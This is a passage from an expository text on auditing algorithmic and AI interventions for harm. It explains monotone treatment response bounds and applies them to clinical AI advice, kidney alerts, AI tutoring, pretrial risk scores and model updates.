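Since passing these tests is such weak evidence for MTR, the case for it has to rest mostly on knowing how the intervention works. Knowing that the intervention is a benefit is not enough. Christy and Kowalski point out that a payment for quitting smoking could weaken a person's own motivation to quit. They also discuss an online experiment that asked a hypothetical question about organ donation. They suggest that when the default answer was to be a donor, some people may have opted out because they felt the default threatened their autonomy.

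Knowing how a treatment works can help identify people for whom MTR is more believable. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) reanalyses an experiment that told men how other men felt about women working, and examines whether they then signed up for a job-search service. The main analysis includes only men who had underestimated other men's support, because the information should, if anything, make them more likely to sign up. A further check allows a limited share of them to respond in the opposite direction. Similarly, if coaching could do harm only by clashing with interviews, the office could separately audit people who had no interviews during the programme's hours, provided it knew their schedules before the lottery.

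The office could also check whether coaching reduces the number of applications people send. An unchanged average would be reassuring but not conclusive, because some people may send more and others fewer. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) therefore bounds the share of people harmed through each causal pathway, instead of relying on that pathway's average effect.

Negative controls, where the treatment should have no effect, guard against the opposite mistake of seeing harm where there is none. For example, coaching cannot change whether someone had a job the year before the lottery. If the coached weekly applicants were less likely to have had a job that year, their lower success rate may reflect a chance imbalance or faulty records. The check matters more when the data come from ordinary records instead of a lottery, because τ(x) could then be negative because ignorability is false,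 even though MTR is true. Finding no difference in a negative control makes the harm more credible, but in a subgroup with a positive effect it doesn't show whether coaching harms anyone.

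## Where AI systems violate monotonicity

Since a trial can refute monotone treatment response (MTR) but cannot confirm it, an auditor also has to ask how the intervention could make someone worse off. Coaching at the employment office could hurt a job seeker's chances if a session clashes with a job interview. Many AI interventions carry a larger risk, because they change the actions of a doctor, a judge or a student who might have done the right thing without them.

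### Advice that overrides a correct judgement

A system that advises doctors corrects some of their mistakes and causes others. To apply MTR here, we treat each case as a person, the advice as the treatment and a correct diagnosis as the good outcome. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases without advice and 88% with it. The advice could have harmed up to 12% of cases, since every harmed case is among the 12% that doctors get wrong with advice. It corrected 8% of cases if it harmed none, and 20% if it harmed 12%.

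The auditor can narrow this range by finding out where the advice was wrong. These invented figures give the same overall accuracy:

| Advice | Share of cases | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with advice | Harmed cases per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0 to 6 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 46 to 66 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 4.6 to 12 |

Wrong advice lowers accuracy by 46 percentage points, so it harms at least 46% of the cases where it occurs, or 4.6% of all cases. That refutes monotone treatment response (MTR), even though the advice helps on average. The comparison requires the system to produce advice for the control cases too, without showing it to anyone.

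In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an AI diagnostic assistant with 13 family doctors in 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. Doctors often make the same mistake unaided, so counting every match as harm would overstate the harm. The 17-point difference suggests that the assistant caused some errors, but the difference is not statistically significant, and some of those doctors might otherwise have made a different mistake.

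A before-and-after design comes closer to showing both outcomes of the same case. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors. Those in the AI arm wrote their own diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. They corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

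These results are weaker evidence that harm was very rare than they seem. The 69 appear to be nearly all the correct first answers in the AI arm, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so 1 in 69 is not the risk of harm when the AI is wrong. The first answers in that arm were also less accurate than the control arm's answers (25.4% against 37.2%). This may be chance, or the doctors may have tried less hard because they knew a suggestion was coming. If they did try less hard, their first answers were not what they would have written without AI, and the design misses any case where expecting help made the answer worse. The final answers alone, 57.5% correct in the AI arm and 37.2% in the control arm, are consistent with the AI having harmed anywhere from 0 to 37.2% of cases.

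Some studies of wrong advice compare it with right advice instead of no advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The least experienced rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a similar comparison, in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training did significantly worse if researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. Neither comparison shows how often the same doctors would have been right alone. A study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline without advice, and accuracy was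 significantly lower with wrong advice.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* concludes from two earlier studies that junior readers of medical images may both gain the most from good advice and lose the most from bad advice. If junior doctors see more of one group's patients, that group could have both more responders and more harmed people. An auditor who knows this should set a higher harm allowance for that group.

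### Alerts that distract or prompt unnecessary action

An alert seems safer than advice because it only draws attention to a fact. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up shown to hospital staff when a patient's kidney function had dropped abruptly, a condition staff often miss. An ethics board classed the trial as minimal risk and waived patients' consent. Among 6,030 patients in six hospitals, the condition got worse or led to dialysis or death within 14 days in 21.3% of those with alerts and 20.9% of those without.

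The average hides a large difference in deaths between hospitals. If survival is the good outcome, the limits on harm are as follows.

| Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts | Patients harmed per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Teaching | 5,265 | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0 to 7.9 |
| Non-teaching | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% | 7.0 to 15.6 |
| All | 6,030 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 0.9 to 8.9 |

Taken at face value, the results imply that alerts caused the deaths of at least 7 in 100 patients in the two non-teaching hospitals. Pooling all six hospitals would have given a lower limit of zero.

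This finding is uncertain because Wilson and colleagues, who had planned to compare the hospitals, chose the split between teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results. The 95% interval for the 7-point difference runs from about 2 to 12 points, without accounting for that choice. A test for differences in deaths across all six hospitals gives only a borderline P value of 0.05. However, the death rate without alerts matches the rate in the same two hospitals two years earlier, so an unusually lucky control group does not explain the result. Wilson and colleagues call the subgroup findings hypothesis-generating, yet also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". The evidence does not prove that such alerts kill patients, but it is strong enough that an audit should not assume they are harmless.

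They could not find the mechanism. Staff ordered intravenous fluids for more of the patients with alerts, and too much fluid can be dangerous, but this did not account for the deaths. Alerts might instead distract staff from more important care or prompt them to intervene unnecessarily. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists a reported near miss of that kind at a hospital in Nevada. After a sepsis alert, a nurse objected that giving the patient fluids could cause a dangerous overload, and a doctor ordered a different treatment.

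Later alerts have been more specific. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts that listed which of a patient's drugs might be damaging the kidneys. Among the 5,060 patients, staff stopped such a drug within a day for 61.1% of those with alerts and 55.9% of those without. The kidney condition got worse or led to dialysis or death in 23.1% of patients with alerts and 25.3% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect again varied between hospitals, so the alert may not be safe everywhere even though the average result is promising.

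Whether an alert counts as harmful can also depend on which outcome is measured. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies and found less worsening of kidney injury with alerts, no reduction in deaths, and more dialysis. An auditor who codes dialysis as a bad outcome would count the increase as harm, but the extra dialysis might be treatment that patients needed and would otherwise have missed.

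Ordinary records are a poor substitute for trials here. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* found that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts reported better patient outcomes. It found that the three randomised trials were less favourable, with two showing signs of harm in particular settings.

### Contact that puts people off

Marketing analysts use trials to predict whom a message will persuade. They call this uplift modelling, which here means estimating τ(x). They call responders "persuadables" and harmed people "sleeping dogs". Sleeping dogs are customers who would stay if left alone but leave when the company contacts them. For example, a renewal offer can remind someone that they are paying for a service they no longer use.

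Suppose a campaign raises the renewal rate from 70% to 72%. It could have driven away anywhere from 0% to 28% of customers while persuading 2% to 30%. Messages from public agencies can also backfire. A job-seeker who gets an automated message saying that a system has flagged them as needing help may feel watched or insulted and stop answering the office's letters.

*For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an uplift model that used data from an early kidney-alert trial of about 2,400 patients in Pennsylvania. The model picked out older patients, women and people with low initial creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, as those who might benefit most. But even if the average benefit in these groups is high, the alerts could still harm some patients. That possibility matters to an auditor who wants the true positive rate (TPR), though not to a company that cares only about total renewals.

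### Help that displaces learning

AI help can also improve a person's performance on the current task but leave them less able to do the next one alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in high-school mathematics. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI.

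| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

The practice figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Bastani and colleagues attribute the fall in exam scores to students using the chatbot as a "crutch".

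If the outcome is the exam score, the lower average refutes MTR for the ordinary chatbot. An auditor who looked only at practice scores would miss this. The hints prevented most of the damage on average, so how a tool works can matter more than which model runs it. But the unchanged average does not prove that the hints harmed nobody.

Asking the students would not have exposed the problem either. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that users of the ordinary chatbot believed they had learned as much as their classmates. An agency that defends monotone treatment response with satisfaction surveys could miss harm in the same way.

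Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, show with a mathematical model how the effect of advice can change sign over time. An algorithm chooses which tests a doctor runs, and the doctor interprets the results. In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in predicting a disease, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The expected squared error of the doctor's prediction is

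error = sum over tests run of (true weight − believed weight)² + sum over tests left out of (true weight)²

Running test 1 adds 0.25 to the error because the doctor badly overrates it, while leaving it out adds only 0.09. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore choose only tests 2 and 3. But suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once:

| Tests run | Error for first patient | Error for each later patient | Total for three patients |
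|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 and 3 | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 |

If the doctor would have run all three tests without the algorithm, the algorithm's advice reduces the error for the first patient and increases it for every later one. Real doctors learn more slowly, so the advice takes longer to start increasing the error, but it eventually does.

If the office gave job-seekers software that wrote their applications, they might find work sooner but struggle when they next had to apply without it. Most trials end too early to detect this later harm. A trial that measured employment after six months could support MTR for that outcome, but it would not show whether MTR holds for employment after three years. The auditor should therefore state the outcome's date with the assumption and judge MTR separately for each date.

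### Decisions that restrict people

In pretrial detention, the "treatment" is a restriction, and the outcome usually reflects the public's interest more than the defendant's. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested a score that estimates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the judge the score only when the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

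The lottery applied to the score, but their monotonicity assumption concerns the judge's decision. They assume that detention never causes a new crime or a missed court date that would not have happened on release. They code a bad outcome as 1, so the assumption is Y(1) ≤ Y(0), which is MTR with the coding reversed. They argue that custody makes it difficult to commit crimes or miss court. They do not assume that custody prevents every crime, because some defendants in their data offended while in custody.

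The assumption lets them learn whether the score helps the judge detain the right people. They call a case "preventable" if the person would offend only when released. Now suppose there are also defendants who would offend only if detained, which they rule out. For any such mixture, the fall in the crime rate caused by showing the score is

fall in crime = (share preventable × rise in their detention rate) − (share who offend only if detained × rise in their detention rate)

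Under MTR the second term is zero, so crime falls only if the judge detains more of the preventable cases. The trial then shows the direction of the score's effect on those cases, even if we don't know how many there are. If MTR is false, crime could also fall because the judge releases more people whom detention would have caused to commit crimes. Anyone using the formula would then wrongly conclude that the score had helped the judge find preventable cases.

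Imai and colleagues also extend MTR to cash bail, assuming that a larger amount never makes an offence more likely. They note that this could fail if raising the money strains defendants financially. In *Triage Score* (2026), a later paper on a similar trial in Utah, Imai, Shin and colleagues include a "backlash" type of defendant, for whom cash bail is counterproductive. Instead of MTR, they assume that the records contain everything the judge knew, and they value decisions in a way that requires only the average outcome under each decision.

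The later approach seems safer for bail. Custody prevents most crime while it lasts, but the Utah researchers followed defendants for two years, and someone who posts bail may spend little of that time in custody. A defendant who loses a job or a home because of a short detention could become more likely to offend afterwards.

Even where MTR is true, the TPR means something different for detention. Kallus and Zhou treat responders as people with a claim to the intervention, but nobody has a claim to detention. A defendant who would not offend either way counts as unaffected, although detention takes away their liberty. An audit on defendants' behalf should therefore take the people who would not offend if released and compare the share detained across groups. This rate depends only on the outcome without detention, so it does not require MTR.

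For fraud flags, the direction of MTR may have to be reversed. Suppose an agency's system flags benefit claims for investigation and holds payment until the investigation ends. If the outcome is whether entitled people are paid on time, a flag can do little except harm, so the natural assumption is Y(1) ≤ Y(0), with 1 still the good outcome. The share harmed among people with features x is then −τ(x), and the formula for the TPR under MTR gives the share of a group's harmed people whom the system flags, so a high value is bad for the group. The reversed assumption fails if a flag helps someone get paid on time, for example because an investigator finds that the payment would have gone to an old bank account.

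### When "treated" means many different outputs

MTR compares one outcome with treatment and one without, so it assumes the treatment is a single thing, which is often not true of a language model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with no AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

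| Format | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Matches with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning is statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong or, for the list, whether its top diagnosis was. The formats are not perfectly comparable, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. Still, an auditor who assessed "assistance from GPT-4" as one treatment would average over tools that affect doctors very differently.

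A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time. A person then has several possible outcomes with treatment, one for each answer they might get. A trial's success rate is an average over those answers, so the bounds remain valid if the mixture of answers stays the same. But MTR is safe to assume only if no possible answer would lead to a bad outcome for someone who would have had a good one without treatment.

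Even if bad answers are rare, they can harm many people when each person asks many questions. Suppose the employment office replaced its coaches with a chatbot that gives a seriously bad answer 2% of the time, and that anyone who would have found a job without coaching fails to find one after a bad answer. Among 100 high scorers, 40 would find a job without coaching. If each asked one question, the chatbot would harm 0.8 of them on average. If each asked 20 independent questions, about a third of the 40 would get at least one bad answer, so the chatbot would harm about 13. A harm allowance large enough to cover this would be about 0.13, nearly twice the breakdown value of 0.069. The assumption that every bad answer prevents someone from finding a job is extreme, but the allowance must still reflect how often people use a system, not only its error rate per answer.

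### When MTR is defensible

MTR is most plausible when the treatment is an extra resource that people can refuse without penalty. Suppose a system decides which job-seekers are offered free bus travel to interviews. Those who decline are in the same position as they would have been without the offer, and those who accept keep everything they already had, so it is hard to see how the offer could stop anyone from getting a job.

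The argument depends on four conditions, and most of the harm described above occurs when one of them fails. One condition is that people lose nothing by refusing the resource. A hospital alert fails this condition because it takes up attention before anyone can dismiss it, and coaching fails it if people who turn it down lose their benefits. Another is that people can tell whether the resource will help them. Doctors could ignore wrong advice and students could choose not to ask for answers, but many could not tell that this would be better for them.

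The person who decides must want the outcome the auditor measures. A student who wants to finish homework quickly may accept help that lowers their exam score. Finally, the resource must add to what people already have or do, not replace it. Coaching can replace time spent on applications, and expecting AI advice can lead a doctor to make less effort.

MTR is also plausible where the treatment physically prevents the bad outcome, as custody does for most crimes while it lasts. And it can follow almost directly from how the auditor defines the outcome. If a system automatically enrols people in a benefit and the outcome is whether they receive it, those who would have applied anyway still receive it. This supports MTR only for receiving the benefit, not for later health or employment.

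Developers can sometimes design a system to make MTR more credible. For example, an AI second reader could be allowed to flag a scan for another look but not to remove a finding a doctor has already made. It cannot directly cause a missed diagnosis, provided the doctor reads as carefully as before. It can still cause false alarms and unnecessary treatment, so the argument applies to detecting disease but not to the patient's overall health.

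None of these arguments rules out harm by pure chance, so an auditor who assumes MTR should still report the breakdown value. MTR also does not cover harm to other people, such as someone who misses out because another person took the last place.

Relaxing MTR is the sensible choice for the employment office, because coaching probably harms only a limited number of people. The table gives a starting point for other decisions. "Relax" means setting a harm allowance above zero, and "drop" means using the trial's bounds with no limit on harm beyond what the success rates imply.

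| Kind of decision | Who is likely to be worse off | What to do with MTR |
|---|---|---|
| Free extra resource that people can refuse | Hardly anyone, apart from bad luck | Assume it, and report the breakdown value |
| Automatic enrolment, with receipt of the benefit as the outcome | Hardly anyone | Assume it for receipt only |
| Coaching or training | People who lose time for applications | Relax it |
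| Automated messages and offers | People who would have done well if left alone | Relax it, or drop it if contact may be unwelcome |
| Alerts to staff | Patients whose staff are distracted or act unnecessarily | Relax it, and drop it where a site shows a negative effect |
| AI advice to experts | People whose case the expert would have got right | Drop it, and record when the advice is wrong |
| AI tutors and writing aids | People who must later manage without the tool | Relax it for work done with the tool, drop it for later skills |
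| Chatbots with variable answers | People who get a rare bad answer | Relax it according to error rate and use, or drop it if these are unknown |
| Detention before trial | People whom detention pushes into crime after release | Assume it at most for crime during custody, relax it for later crime |
| Cash bail | People under financial strain | Drop it |
| Fraud flags that hold payments | Entitled people who are paid late or not at all | Drop it, and consider the reversed assumption |

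## Applying a trial's bounds to a changed system or population

A trial tests one system on one population during one period, and all three soon change after deployment. Developers retrain the model, the agency moves its cutoff, and next year's applicants face a different job market. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) consider conventional trials ill-suited to clinical AI because the trials are slow and fixed while the algorithms keep changing. Few agencies can afford a new trial after every update, so an auditor has to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

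### A new rule for the same intervention

The employment office's trial gives both success rates in all four cells, whatever the policy does there, so the auditor can audit a different rule by changing only Z in the formulas. If the office coached group 1's low scorers instead of its high scorers, the group's TPR would fall from 0.80 to 0.20 under MTR. Without MTR, its range would move from 0.44–0.92 to 0.08–0.56.

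This works only if the new rule uses features that the trial recorded before the lottery. Suppose a new rule selects half of group 1 using an online test that did not exist during the trial. Under MTR, 12.5% of the group are responders, but the selected half could include all of them or none, so the TPR could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

A switch between rules can also cost people jobs, even if coaching harms nobody, because some responders lose their coaching. Kallus gives sharp bounds on how many people such a switch would hurt. In the office's case, people lose a job through the switch if they are responders who lose coaching or harmed people who gain it. The trial already limits how many of each there are in every cell. This is what would happen if the office coached the low scorers instead of the high scorers:

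| Per 100 members | Lose a job through the switch | Gain a job through the switch | Net change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group 1, under MTR | 10 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| Group 1, trial alone | 10 to 40 | 2.5 to 32.5 | −7.5 |
| Group 2, under MTR | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Group 2, trial alone | 5 to 40 | 5 to 40 | 0 |

Group 2's job rate would not change, although at least one in ten of its members would have a different outcome. Under MTR, a change of policy is harmless only if the new rule adds places without taking any away.

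### Trials that enrolled only flagged people

Many trials of risk models randomise the intervention only among people the model flags, so they provide no randomised comparison for the additional people a newer model would flag. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose reusing data from the old trial's participants whom both models flag and recruiting new participants mainly among people whom only the new model flags.

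The saving depends on how closely the models' rankings match. Nercessian and colleagues took the 5% of cases that a newer model ranked as riskiest and counted how many were also in an older model's top 5%. The overlap was 46.6% for a pair of breast cancer models, 49.6% for heart disease and 64.8% for sepsis. It was only 2.5% when the older breast model had learned to predict breast density instead of cancer. In simulated screening studies, reuse cut recruitment by 46.6% and saved over $2.8 million.

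The design assumes that patients with the same output have the same outcomes whichever model produced it. Nercessian and colleagues list conditions to check, including that the patients are similar, outcomes are defined identically, care after a flag is the same, and clinicians follow both models' advice.

Even a valid trial of this kind is not enough to audit the TPR, because it leaves out responders whom the model does not flag. If the office had held its lottery only among high scorers, up to 80 of every 100 low scorers in group 1 could have been responders. The group's TPR could then have been anywhere from 0.20 to 1, even under MTR.

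### A new model that advises people

When a model only gives advice, its effect also depends on whether people follow it. Doctors may act on an alert from a model they trust and ignore the same alert from one that is often wrong. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) allows for this when it uses an old trial to bound the average outcome under a new model. The trials it considers randomly assign hospitals or other groups of users to different models or to no model.

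The bounds depend on three main assumptions. First, if two models give the same output for a patient, the patient does at least as well with the better-performing model as with the other. Second, when a model gives a neutral output, such as no alert, staff act as they would without a model. Third, outcomes lie between known limits, such as 0 and 1.

For each kind of patient, the auditor looks for trial arms with the same output as the new model. If that output is neutral, those arms give the average outcome exactly. If it is an alert, an arm with a worse model than the new one gives a lower limit, and an arm with a better model gives an upper limit. If no arm raised an alert for such patients, their average outcome could take any possible value. Chen and Oberst prove that these are the narrowest possible bounds without further assumptions.

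Lowering an alert threshold is therefore much harder to evaluate than raising it. If the new threshold adds alerts for 10% of patients, and no trial arm raised alerts for those patients, the range for average survival is at least 10 percentage points wide. An extra arm that raises an alert for every patient would in principle supply the missing data, but staff would soon ignore the alerts. Chen and Oberst instead recommend testing several reasonable models in the same trial.

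They also show by simulation why an agency should not simply deploy the most accurate update. Four equally common kinds of patient have a 90%, 70%, 60% or 50% risk of a disease. Staff already watch the 90% patients closely, so an alert adds little there and a great deal elsewhere. Neither trial model raised alerts for the 90% patients. These figures for two new models follow from the simulation's inputs:

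| New model raises alerts for | Accuracy | True survival | Bounds from the old trial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The 90% and 70% patients | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 63% |
| The 70%, 60% and 50% patients | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 83% |

The ranges do not overlap, so with enough data the less accurate model would look better when judged by the old trial. But the simulated patients satisfy all the assumptions, and real patients may not.

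### Using the true label to narrow the bounds

Zhang and colleagues object that trust in a better model does not always help, because a doctor who trusts a good model will also follow it when it is wrong. They therefore use the true label for each case, such as the diagnosis recorded at discharge, and replace the assumption about performance with two others.

One assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. The other is that when two models make the same prediction, the outcome with the model that has the better record is at least as good if the prediction is right and at least as bad if it is wrong, because people are more likely to act on that model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues measure each model's record separately for different kinds of patient, since users learn where a model is reliable. They keep the assumptions about neutral outputs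 and known limits.

To find the lower bound, the auditor takes each combination of features and true label and uses the first of four branches that fits:

| Branch | When it applies | Lower limit on the average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The new model's output is neutral, and so was some arm's | The average in those arms, which is also the upper limit |
| Monotonic | Some arm made the same non-neutral prediction, with a record no better than the new model's if the prediction is right, or no worse if it is wrong | The average in the arm with the closest such record |
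| Correct | The new model is right and some arm was wrong | The best average among the arms that were wrong |
| Default | Nothing above applies | The worst possible outcome |

The upper bound works the same way in reverse. For example, if the new model is wrong where some arms were right, its average outcome can be no higher than the lowest average among those arms.

Suppose the new model correctly diagnoses pneumonia in a group of patients. In the trial, a model with a better record also diagnosed pneumonia in such patients, and 85% of them survived. Another model diagnosed bronchitis, and 70% survived. The survival rate for these patients under the new model is then between 70% and 85%. If the true diagnosis were unknown, the 70% could not be used and the lower limit would be zero.

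The assumption about correct predictions resembles MTR, with a correct prediction as the treatment. Zhang and colleagues state it for every individual, but their bounds depend only on averages. The bounds therefore hold even if a correct prediction harms some people by chance, as long as people with the same features and true label do at least as well on average with correct predictions as with wrong ones.

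A trial can refute these assumptions by the following comparisons:

- Where one arm was right and another wrong, outcomes should not be better in the arm that was wrong.
- Where two models made the same prediction, outcomes should not be worse with the better model if the prediction was right, or better with it if the prediction was wrong.
- Where two arms gave the neutral output, outcomes should be the same.

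Comparing two models that made the same non-neutral prediction requires at least two models in the trial, which is another reason to test several. Passing all three checks does not prove that the assumptions hold for a model outside the trial.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on data from the Dane County trial of risk scores, with simulated judges and outcomes. The outcome is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards appearing in court and subtracts a penalty for bail.

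| Existing evidence | New model | Width, Zhang and colleagues | Width, Chen and Oberst |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trial of alerts for risk scores above 3 | Alerts for scores above 1 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Trial of alerts for risk scores above 3 | Alerts from a new score | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Records from before any alerts | Alerts for scores above 3 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Records from before any alerts | Alerts for scores above 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

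The bounds contained the true value every time. Those in the top row are wide because the new model raises alerts for 80% of defendants, compared with 28% in the trial, and 37% of defendants fell into the default branch for the lower bound. Since the real trial found little overall effect, even bounds 0.12 wide might not show whether an update helps. The simulation also assumes that judges give more weight to a more precise model, so it shows how narrow the bounds can be but is not evidence that real judges behave that way.

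The method requires that the true labels can be observed and that the predictions do not affect them. When a judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have appeared without it. Zhang and colleagues show that the method still works if the chance that a label is missing depends only on recorded features. When they broke that condition by hiding the labels of everyone given bail, the width in the third row rose from 0.14 to 0.20, but the bounds still contained the true value. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their bounds are sharp.

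For a system that allocates coaching, the true label is whether someone is a responder, which nobody ever observes. The bounds also apply only to average outcomes. An auditor can calculate them for each group and compare how much an update adds, but averages do not determine how many responders a group has, so the method does not bound a TPR gap.

### When the population changes

When only the mix of recorded features changes, the auditor can reweight the cells. Suppose the office opens a branch where 20% of group 1 have high scores instead of 50%. Under MTR, responders with high scores then make up 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the group, and responders with low scores make up 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%. The TPR falls from 0.80 to 0.50, which equals group 2's TPR if group 2's mix has not changed. The gap of 0.30 then disappears, although neither the policy nor the effect of coaching on any kind of person has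 changed.

Reweighting cannot correct for anything outside the recorded features, such as a recession or a new employer in town. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) compared effects across sites and found that recorded features did not fully explain why the effects differed. Prediction intervals that allowed only for differences in recorded features missed too many results. However, the size of the shift in recorded features helped to predict the size of the unrecorded shift, and intervals based on this relationship were reliable without being too wide.

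An auditor can also ask how much drift would overturn the finding. Let each of the office's success rates differ from the trial's by up to d. Each average effect can then change by up to 2d, and under MTR the lowest TPR in group 1 meets the highest in group 2 when

(0.20 − 2d) / 0.25 = (0.10 + 2d) / 0.20

This gives d = 0.017, so a drift of less than two percentage points could erase the gap even if coaching harms nobody. The office's current records show how coached high scorers and uncoached low scorers are doing. If those rates have not changed, only the other two rates in each group are uncertain, and the breakdown value for drift doubles to 0.033.

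### Competition for jobs and places

All the bounds so far assume that coaching one person does not affect another's outcome. When vacancies are limited, a coached job-seeker may take a job that someone else would have got. Suppose 60 of 100 coached people and 40 of 100 uncoached people find work, but 90 of the 200 would have found work if the office had coached nobody. Coaching then raised the number of people in work by 10, although comparing the two groups suggests 20.

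A person may also be a responder when few others get coaching but not when many do. The trial's bounds therefore apply when the share of people coached is the same as in the trial, and may not hold if the office doubles its places. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) explains how economists deal with this by using two lotteries. One sets the proportion of job-seekers who get help in each local labour market, and the other picks who gets it. Comparing uncoached people across markets then shows how much they lose to coached competitors.

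Hospitals face the same problem when alerts send more patients to a limited number of intensive-care beds. Randomising patients within one hospital would miss the effect on those who find the beds full, so the trial may need to randomise whole hospitals.

### Decision-makers who learn from earlier cases

Even without scarcity, one case can affect the next when the same person decides both. Raji and Liu model a judge whose willingness to follow a risk score depends on experience. That willingness may rise as the judge sees the score more often, or fall when more cases are flagged as high-risk than the judge can respond to or after the score proves wrong.

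Suppose that when a judge and a score disagree, the probability that the judge follows the score is 30% plus 0.4 times the share of past cases that came with a score. The score recommends detention 20 percentage points more often than the judge would choose it alone. If a trial provides the score in half the cases, the judge follows it in 50% of disagreements, and detention rises by 10 points in those cases. With the score in every case, the judge would follow it in 70% of disagreements, and detention would rise by 14 points. The trial therefore understates the effect of full deployment. If the judge instead ignores high-risk flags more often after seeing more of them, the trial overstates the effect.

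Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later ones in the Dane County trial, which had one judge, and found no effect. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not detect whether the judge learns to respond differently depending on how often a score appears, because it shuffles the order of cases without changing that frequency. When they simulated several judges with the trial's data, changing how often each judge saw the score altered its estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The size of these changes depends on their model of the judges, but the simulation suggests that a trial's design could create or hide a gap between groups.

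### Effects that change with repeated use

A tool's effect in its first week may differ from its effect a year later. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with this. They define four effects, which these invented accuracy rates for doctors on the same date illustrate. Doctors who have never had the tool are right 80% of the time, and doctors using it for the first time are right 88% of the time. Doctors who have always had it are right 84% of the time with it and 76% of the time on the day they lose it.

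| Effect | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---:|
| Immediate | First use against never | +8 points |
| Habituation | Always against first use | −4 points |
| Global | Always against never | +4 points |
| Skilling | Just lost it against never | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation, so a short trial would show twice the benefit that remains later. The skilling effect also means that "untreated" can be ambiguous in an audit. If the hospital withholds the tool from a few random cases after a year, it measures how well doctors do without a tool they have come to rely on (76%), not how well they would have done had they never had it (80%). Comparing the 84% with the 76% would make the tool look twice as useful as it is.

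To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some decision-makers always to have the tool, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at staggered dates. In one of their simulations, where decision-makers agree with the tool more and more often, this design estimated the global effect more accurately than a case-by-case lottery only with at least 175 decision-makers if the change was strong, and about 3,700 if it was weak. They note that if only the global effect matters, it is more efficient to assign each decision-maker to have the tool always or never. That simpler design would probably suit an office with a few dozen caseworkers better.

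### What to keep collecting

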